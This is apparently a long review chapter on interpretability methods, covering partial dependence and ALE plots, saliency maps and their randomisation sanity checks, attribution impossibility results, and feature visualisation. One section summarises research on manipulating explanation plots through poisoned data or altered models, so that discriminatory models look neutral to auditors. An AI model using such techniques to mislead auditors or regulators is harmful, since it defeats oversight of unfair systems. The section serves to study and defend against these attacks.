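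Partial dependence curves can be inaccurate even when the network predicts well. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂, with outputs x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a network with ten hidden units. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out from training, the network explained about 97 per cent of the variance, close to the maximum the noise allows. But in 50 repetitions with new data, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

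The held-out points also lie near the line, so the accuracy figure does not cover the places where the plot evaluates the network. At x₁ = 0.3, nearly all realistic values of x₂ lie between about 0.16 and 0.44. If the points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about seven in ten of the altered rows fall outside this range. The plot still shows the network's exact average output on the altered rows, but few people who look at it want to know that average.

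### Accumulated local effects

Averaging only over rows in which x₁ is already close to x avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but it mixes up the effects of correlated inputs. If f = x₂ and the two inputs rise together, the curve for x₁ rises even though f does not depend on x₁. Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the realistic parts of ICE curves has the same problem.

Apley's alternative, which he later published in a journal with Zhu, averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. To draw an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot for x₁, the analyst

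1. cuts the range of x₁ into K intervals with edges z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K, usually so that each holds about the same number of rows;
2. takes each row in interval k and computes how much the prediction changes when x₁ goes from one edge of the interval to the other, with the row's other inputs unchanged;
3. averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

If n_k is the number of rows in interval k, and x lies in interval k(x), then

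ALE(x) = Σ_{k ≤ k(x)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, cᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, cᵢ)] − constant,

where the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. Every row moves only within its own interval, so the altered inputs stay close to real ones. For f = x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term cancels in each difference and leaves the correct straight line. In all 50 repetitions of Apley's simulation, the ALE curves for the network were close to the true effects.

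Apley's ALE plots are also faster to compute than partial dependence plots. They need two runs of the model per data point, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one run per data point for every plotted value. Both methods were applied to a tree-based model that used census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned over $50,000. Each ALE plot took about 9 seconds, and each partial dependence plot took about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so unrealistic combinations do not always distort the average. Researchers still use ALE. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, applies it with 20 intervals to a model that predicts the time until an event.

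#### What ALE plots get wrong

ALE plots don't fix the first problem, that opposite effects cancel. In the example where x₂ is −1 or +1, the prediction rises with x₁ for half of the rows in each interval and falls for the other half, so the ALE curve for x₁x₂ is also flat.

With correlated inputs the same function gives a stranger result. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Among rows with x₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz, and this is also the average slope of f in the x₁ direction. Adding up these slopes gives

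ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2.

(Apley's 2016 text omits the division by 2.) If ρ is positive, the curve is U-shaped, although f is a straight line in x₁ for every fixed x₂. The left side comes mostly from rows with negative x₂ and the right side mostly from rows with positive x₂. No single row's prediction would follow the curve if x₁ moved across its whole range. The partial dependence curve for this function is flat. Apley doubts that either curve is more meaningful, and advises against reading single-input curves alone when interactions are strong.

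Using fewer, wider intervals moves rows further from their real values, while using more, narrower ones leaves few rows in each and makes the averages noisy.

More generally, staying close to the data changes what a method measures. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, points out that when a method shuffles an input's values among the rows, the results have a different meaning if the shuffle respects correlations. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores often differ drastically between methods that stay close to the data and those that don't.

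### Plots altered to look harmless

A partial dependence curve depends on both the model and the dataset, so someone who wants to mislead an auditor can alter either.

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) changed the data but not the model. In one test, with a model that predicts heart attacks from 13 medical inputs, they could make the curve for age slope either up or down by changing the values of two other inputs. They describe the change in the data as small. The average Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.027 for the upward version and 0.021 for the downward one. They calculated this distance one variable at a time, so it would not reveal altered rows that combine ordinary values in unrealistic ways.

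They also changed the data behind the plot for the patient's sex, while keeping the model the same. One altered dataset gave an even prediction of about 0.5, which would reassure an auditor, and another gave about 0.7 for one outcome, which would suggest unfairness.

Flexible models were easier to attack. Baniecki and colleagues measured the mean squared distance between the original age curve and the most different one they could produce. It was 2 millionths for a linear model, 20 millionths for a random forest and 501 millionths for a neural network. The neural network's figure corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.022 in the predicted probability, after they removed any overall rise or fall of the curve. Such a shift could reverse a shallow trend but not a steep one. The attack also works only if the auditor cannot access the original data, as Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge.

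In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) changed the model rather than the data, so an auditor could check the data and find nothing wrong. Their altered model differs from the original mainly on unrealistic combinations of inputs. They tested this approach on car insurance claims and on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. In both cases, the plots made a discriminatory model look neutral, while almost all of its predictions for real people stayed the same. A single altered model could produce several misleading plots.

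The original and altered models have different plots even though they agree on nearly all the data. In the earlier example, g(x) = f(x) + c·D(x)² had the same plot as f(x) but different values elsewhere. An auditor who compared the altered model's predictions for real pairs of similar people would have a better chance of noticing the discrimination, because the model still discriminates on real inputs. ALE plots should also be harder to fool this way because they use inputs close to real ones, but Baniecki and colleagues left attacks on them to future work.

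This risk matters in practice because regulators rely on partial dependence plots. Xin and colleagues report that the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, in its guidance, expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to supply these plots.

### When the curve describes a cause

People often read a rising curve as evidence that increasing the input would increase the real outcome. Xin and colleagues cite a result by Zhao and Hastie that gives the condition for this. The curve estimates the causal effect of x₁ on the outcome Y if the other inputs c satisfy the back-door criterion. This means that they account for every common cause that links x₁ to Y, and that x₁ does not affect any of them. The average outcome if someone set x₁ to x for everybody is then

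Σ_c E[Y | x₁ = x, c]·P(c),

where P(c) is the share of people with other inputs c. Partial dependence computes the same average with f in place of the true expected outcome, so f also has to be accurate for all the combinations in the sum.

A trial that assigns treatments at random comes close to meeting these requirements. No common cause links the treatment to the outcome, and the altered rows are realistic because any patient could have received either treatment. If the model is accurate, the curve for treatment then estimates the average causal effect. That average can be zero even if the treatment helps some patients and harms others, as with x₁x₂.

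Apley's census model does not meet the condition. Its inputs include education and occupation, and education affects which occupation people enter. A curve that varies education while holding occupation fixed leaves out education's effect on income through occupation. The inputs also exclude family background, which may affect both education and income.

If the back-door condition does not hold, the plot can answer questions only about the model. For example, a regulator who asks whether an insurer's prices rise with a customer's age does not need to know what causes accidents, because the question is about the prices. The regulator still needs to know which customers the average includes, and whether prices rise for some of them and fall for others.

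## Saliency maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map covers every input at once for a single prediction, whereas a partial dependence plot shows how one input affects predictions averaged over many cases. The map is an image the same size as the photograph the network classified, and the brightness of each pixel shows how much the matching pixel in the photograph mattered to the score for a chosen label. People use these maps to check whether a network bases its answer on the right part of the picture, such as the bones in an X-ray rather than the hospital's tag in the corner.

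### How the maps score a pixel

Let S(x) be the network's score for the label. The simplest map shows the gradient,

E_j(x) = ∂S/∂x_j,

which is the slope of the score when only pixel j changes. If the score is linear, S = w·x, the map shows the weights w themselves.

The gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood of x, and it can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting the input to zero would remove the whole score. Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to x:

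IG_j(x) = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a value of 1, the full rise. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation. Normally the calculation works backwards from the score through the layers, and at each ReLU it passes a value on only if that unit was active for the image. Guided backpropagation also sets negative values to zero there. The resulting maps are much cleaner and often look like line drawings, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

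Several other methods build on these. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient, which gives a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heatmap by the guided backpropagation map.

### Randomising what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency methods with two null comparisons. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

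In its weight test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and redraws the saliency map after each step. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier. The paper also randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In its label test, it shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. The paper runs this test on smaller networks, trained on handwritten digits and images of clothing.

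They compared the maps from before and after randomisation by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the maps' values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the pattern of light and dark in small patches. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

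The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its label.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the saliency map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had been randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop with an Inception network.

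The multiplication by x_j − x̄_j can produce this split by itself. In a digit image that is 80 per cent black, with a black baseline, every black pixel gets a value of exactly zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape in the map comes mostly from the image. Even if two networks had unrelated random gradients, their maps would have the same zero pixels, and the rank correlation without signs would be about 0.98. With signs it would average zero, since each remaining pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in either map.

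### Why the maps trace edges

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its maps need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues looked for one in a very small network, which slides one 3-by-3 filter across a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. In a patch of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the ReLUs are all active or all inactive and the gradient is constant. Across an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The map therefore outlines the objects in the image even if the filter is random.

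An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network or training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. In most photographs, the most prominent edges belong to the labelled object. If the photograph shows a bird, a viewer who expects the network to use the bird sees its outline in the map and takes this as confirmation.

### Recovering the image from random filters

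*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters. The plain gradient gives random noise in the same network.

The proof considers one image patch y at a time. Let w be a filter whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation c. The filter is active on the patch if w·y > 0. All active filters point partly in the direction of y, while their components in other directions cancel on average. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is

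c·y / (√(2π)·‖y‖),

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with weights that are never negative, because it has removed the negative values, so the patch survives in the sum. The plain gradient gives the filters random weights of both signs, and the patch cancels along with everything else. The division by ‖y‖ means that faint patches come out as strong as bright ones, so the map recovers the pattern of the image but not its contrast.

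This takes fewer filters when the patch is smaller. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch is the entire image. They found that 4,096 hidden units in such a network gave only noise for a full-size photograph. They also found that 70,000 units gave a worse picture of a reduced photograph than 64 filters did in a convolutional network. This is good evidence that the small filters, rather than anything the network has learned, make the maps legible.

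Training changes the maps somewhat. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, guided backpropagation reproduced fine detail with random weights but left out much of the background with trained weights. The map therefore depends on the trained convolutional layers, whereas Adebayo and colleagues reported no change in guided backpropagation maps.

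But the filtering is nearly the same for every label. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues drew maps for two randomly chosen labels and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, so it can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

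### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the randomisation test. If an image contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights that digit, but a random network may respond to it too. The two maps then agree even though the method works. The test is meant to measure the causal effect of the network, trained or random, on the map. The task confounds this effect because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher draws the maps for.

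They designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image was two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the espresso's group, so the network could ignore the baboon. In the maps they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight the relevant object, and the maps look different from those of a random network.

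Yona and Greenfeld judged these selected examples by eye, without computing a similarity score over many images. The examples are also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because a network trained to ignore baboons can learn convolutional filters that discard them, and guided backpropagation shows what the filters let through. The digit map and the shape map came from two separately trained networks, so they do not show that the method can distinguish two labels within one network.

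Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures similarity. One factor in the SSIM of two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole score is close to zero, the best possible result in the randomisation test. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would pass. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good score.

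They also object to randomising from the top down. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where g contains the randomised upper layers and φ contains the lower layers, which keep their trained weights. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should not change much when the network's output hardly changes. This objection no longer applies once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation maps persisted even then.

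Finally, Binder and colleagues compared the methods in an occlusion test. They blurred the most highlighted regions of an image, one after another, and recorded how the network's score changed. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. A map of edges could do well because blurring an object's edges removes much of what any image classifier uses.

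Despite these objections, a map's sensible appearance does not show that it reflects what a network learned, because a random network can also produce a sensible-looking map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method for explaining a network must depend on that network. The critics refute only the use of the test to rank methods or to certify those that pass.

### Recent use of the tests

The randomisation test is still common, and researchers have extended it to the features of language models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because maps made of random dots, drawn afresh each time, would also have changed.

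*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) combines randomisation with occlusion. When the last stage of the network and its classifier were randomised, the Grad-CAM maps no longer resembled the hand at all. The study then compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. When the network received only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.40 per cent on average. The Grad-CAM maps, which cover the whole hand and some of its surroundings, were more faithful even though they were less sharp. Some of the difference may arise because a smaller region gives the network fewer pixels.

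Occlusion tests have a weakness too, because a partly blurred or blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that the results depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted label or the true one. It also describes a benchmark by Sara Hooker and others that retrains the network after removing the highlighted pixels, so that the altered images are familiar to it. Several methods did about as well on this benchmark as a random ranking of the pixels.

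Different tests also measure different properties under the same name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several definitions of "faithfulness" that are not equivalent. One requires the values in a map to add up to the change in the score from the baseline, which integrated gradients satisfy by construction.

### Planting a false cue

A more direct way to test a map is to use a network whose predictions have a known basis. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a false cue to the training images of one class, so that the network could learn the cue instead of the medical signs. One network had to estimate a child's stage of growth from hand X-rays, and they put a hospital tag on every image from before puberty. In other versions the cue was stripes or a blurred background. They did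 the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They used a network as a "spurious" example if more than 85 per cent switched, and as a "normal" example if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue and class.

They then gave the networks images with the tag and computed the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

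| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network does not | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag would have little reason to conclude that the network used it. For the dog photographs, the gradient map even matches the ideal better for the normal network than for the one that relies on the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

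An engineer who does not suspect a tag may have only images without one. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on such images, and concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. That is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Interpreting these values would require knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks trained from different seeds are. An engineer would also have no normal network for comparison.

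An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gives firmer evidence. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Some also saw SmoothGrad maps, others the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a label. The researchers told half of the groups that the classifier might rely on a false cue.

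Without that warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious network a median rating of 4, and people with any of the three explanations gave it a 3. So the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. With the warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. The SmoothGrad group still gave it a 3, although they now knew what kind of fault to look for.

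*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. But someone who already suspects a particular cue doesn't need a map. They can add the cue to a few hundred images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks.

### What the values cannot reveal

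Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods can fail to answer simple questions about a network near a given input. An attribution method assigns each input a number Φ_j, which a saliency map displays as brightness. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The numbers add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over a baseline, Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline. The baseline may be a single black image or the whole training set.
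- **Linearity.** If f is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then Φ_j is the number that the method would give to f_j alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over the sets of other inputs that could be present with it.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when x_j increases by up to δ. The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the interval from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, which is true of a black image unless x_j is nearly black. It also assumes that the set of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

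A case with one input shows how the proof works. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0, so completeness requires Φ = f(1) − f(0). One model is the straight line f(x) = 4 + x. Another also starts at 4, rises to 5.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls with slope −1, passing through 5 at x = 1. Both have Φ = 1, but near x = 1 the first model's output rises with x while the second's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any number Φ, some model has both. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the model can depend on x_j alone.

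Any rule that uses only Φ must treat the two models alike. If it outputs "falling" with probability t, it is correct for the falling model with probability t and for the rising one with probability 1 − t. These probabilities add up to 1, the same as for a coin toss. The theorem states that, for every such rule, the lowest success rate over all rising models and the lowest over all falling models add up to at most 1. A positive value therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input increases the output, and a value of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

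The plain gradient is not complete, and it gives the correct answer if δ is small enough. Integrated gradients and SHAP can fail no matter how small δ is, because their values depend on the network's output at a distant baseline.

#### Whether trained networks behave this way

The models in the proof, like the function built earlier from a plot and a distance term, may not resemble any that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they varied one input by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output rose, and whether it changed more than it did for most inputs. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions.

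SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model near the input) did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

The image result is less relevant to how people read saliency maps. Each test concerned a single pixel, but viewers usually draw conclusions about a region, such as the tag or the bird's head. The theorem, however, extends to groups of inputs.

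*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about ranking inputs by importance. If two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can disagree about which matters more, and according to the paper, no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A proof-checking program has verified the paper's four-line core argument.

#### Asking the network directly

The theorem leaves open a plain alternative, which is to run the network on altered inputs. Suppose the slope of f is at most L, and someone wants to know whether changing one input within an interval of length δ can shift the output by ε. A bump of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide, unless the end of the interval cuts it off. A random point in the interval therefore lands on it with probability at least 2ε/(Lδ), and n random points find it with probability at least

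1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the network detect the bump 92 per cent of the time. The test never gives a false alarm, because it reports an effect only when a run has shown one.

This method needs a limit on the slope, as did Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's check between grid points. The number of runs it needs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing ten pixels of a possible watermark with a success rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs, which is feasible. Testing all 3,072 numbers in a small photograph would take too many, so the user has to choose beforehand which pixels to test.

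## Synthetic images that maximally activate a unit

Feature visualisation is the search for an image that makes a unit's activation as high as possible. It is meant to show what the unit responds to in general, whereas a saliency map concerns one prediction about one photograph. If the image is full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009, and the standard version comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

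### From noise to a picture

Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an image x. The search starts from an image of random noise and repeats one step many times:

x ← x + η∇a(x).

Here η is the step size. Multi-step attacks on classifiers work similarly, but they increase the loss instead of an activation and limit the total change to the image.

In a convolutional layer, a researcher can maximise a filter's activation at one position or over its whole channel, which covers every position. Olah and colleagues mostly used whole channels. To make an image for a label, a researcher can maximise the label's score or its probability, but the probability can also rise because other labels' scores fall. If there are two labels and both have a score of 3, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first label's probability to 0.99 without adding any evidence for it. Olah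 and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising scores, although they mention that this may be because probabilities are harder to optimise.

Olah and colleagues think that the meaningless fine patterns from an unconstrained search are closely related to adversarial examples. They trace them partly to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The constraints that researchers add to suppress them are of three main kinds:

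- A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up.
- A learned prior restricts the search to images that resemble real photographs, according to a second model trained on such photographs.

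Olah and colleagues made most of their published images with 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image by the strengths of its wave patterns instead of its pixels, which changes the path of the search.

### What the constraints contribute

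For a very simple unit, one can calculate how a frequency penalty changes the picture. Let x_k be the strength of the wave pattern with frequency k in the image, and let the unit's activation be Σ w_k x_k. A penalty on squared differences between neighbouring pixels grows roughly with the square of the frequency, so the search maximises

Σ w_k x_k − (λ/2) Σ k² x_k².

The maximum is at x_k = w_k/(λk²). If the unit gives equal weight to a coarse pattern with k = 1 and a fine one with k = 10, the coarse pattern is 100 times as strong in the picture. A viewer would wrongly conclude that fine texture hardly matters to this unit. Olah and colleagues note that frequency penalties suppress genuine edges along with the noise.

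A learned prior can add content to the image that the unit doesn't respond to. If nearly all the photographs the prior was trained on show dogs on grass, the image for a unit that responds only to fur may show a dog on grass. Olah and colleagues find that learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but that it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the prior.

Other choices also affect the picture. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether their wave description only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped the search after 6, 32 or 512 steps for different images in one figure, choosing whichever looked best. They say nobody has a principled rule for when to stop.

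A researcher can keep the unit fixed and vary the constraint. Differences between the pictures then come from the constraint, though what stays the same may still come from a bias that all the constraints share. As a null comparison, a researcher can also run the same search on a random weighted combination of units. Olah and colleagues found that pictures for random combinations often seem meaningful too, but less often than pictures for single units. A meaningful picture is therefore only modest evidence that the network has a unit dedicated to what the picture shows.

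### A unit whose best image is a grey square

The picture can mislead even if the search is perfect and has no constraints, as with the noise-detecting unit that Huszár (2017), in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, imagines. A formula makes the example exact. Suppose each of the image's d numbers is an independent standard normal variable, with 0 for mid-grey, and the unit's activation is the logarithm of the noise's probability density:

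a(x) = −½‖x‖² + constant.

The unit's activation is highest at x = 0, a plain grey square. A typical image of the static that the unit detects is at distance √d from that square, so it produces an activation lower by d/2, or 1,536 for a small colour image. A unit that detects noise with a different texture, such as soft blotches, can have the same grey maximum, so two units that detect different textures can have identical pictures.

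In their figures, Olah and colleagues set synthetic images beside photographs that strongly activate the same unit. Commenting on these figures, Huszár argues that the unit may still detect what the photographs suggest even when the synthetic images look different, because the input that maximizes a function in many dimensions may look nothing like the inputs that usually give high values.

Huszár's example depends on what the unit computes. A unit with activation −|‖x‖² − d| also detects noise, but its value is about −60 for typical noise images and −3,072 for the grey square, so the search would never return the square. The example shows that the best image can be unrepresentative, but only experiments can show whether it is for a trained unit. Geirhos and colleagues report that synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, which suggests that the search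 does find unusual images.

### Several patterns in one unit

A single image can also show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore generate several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as Inception-V1, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way, but all had a furry texture. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur. They then checked this against photographs that activate the unit and found it broadly right. One of the photographs showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

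Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no simple name fit it. A single picture would not have shown this mix. Olah and colleagues take such units as a sign that individual neurons may not be the right parts to divide a network into.

The extra term can add unrelated details to the images, such as stray eyes, just to make them differ. It also doesn't divide the images as a person would, for example into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls for a unit that responds to balls.

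Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of units encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a clearly separate part of the task, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's. The varied images help with the first assumption. The other two concern how the unit affects the rest of the network, which no picture of the input that most activates it can show.

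### Predicting activations from the pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's activation for new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested this. Researchers showed participants synthetic images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, then asked them which of two photographs activates the unit more. For comparison, they also ran the test with photographs in place of the synthetic images.

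With synthetic images, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64 per cent of trials, because 64 plus half of the remaining 36 is 82. With only one synthetic reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent, which means they knew the answer in 30 per cent of trials under the same assumption.

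Photographs were significantly more informative than synthetic images, and participants who saw them were faster and more confident. The advantage held in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for hand-picked and randomly chosen units. Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple baseline and argue that any new method should at least improve on it.

The test is easier than predicting activations in general. Geirhos and colleagues point out that one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The results therefore provide little evidence about photographs with intermediate activations.

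The test may also favour photographs unfairly. Olah and colleagues argue that a search can separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs with it. Suppose a unit responds to fur, and most of the furry things in the dataset are dogs. Someone who has seen only photographs may conclude that the unit detects dogs. The dogs in the new photographs have fur too, so that person will still choose correctly in nearly every trial, and someone who knows the unit responds to fur will have no advantage.

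Zimmermann, Borowski and others examined this possible advantage in 2021, in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They found no evidence that a widely used feature visualization method gives people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives do, a finding that Geirhos and colleagues quote. Synthetic images showed no clear benefit even on the question for which they should be most useful, though this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

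Larger models have not solved the problem either, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) conclude in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network through its internal parts.

#### Whether simpler units are easier

Geirhos and colleagues reused the data on 84 units of Inception-V1 from the 2023 experiments to find out why people understand some units better than others. They suspected that units that behave more like linear functions are easier to understand. The gradient of a linear function points the same way everywhere, so for each unit they started a search from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step.

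People did better on units whose gradient turned less during the first few steps. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.001), so the measure accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in rank. The correlation was weaker when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure of linearity, how far the search path deviated from a straight line, had no detectable relation to people's performance. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

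### Altered pictures, unaltered answers

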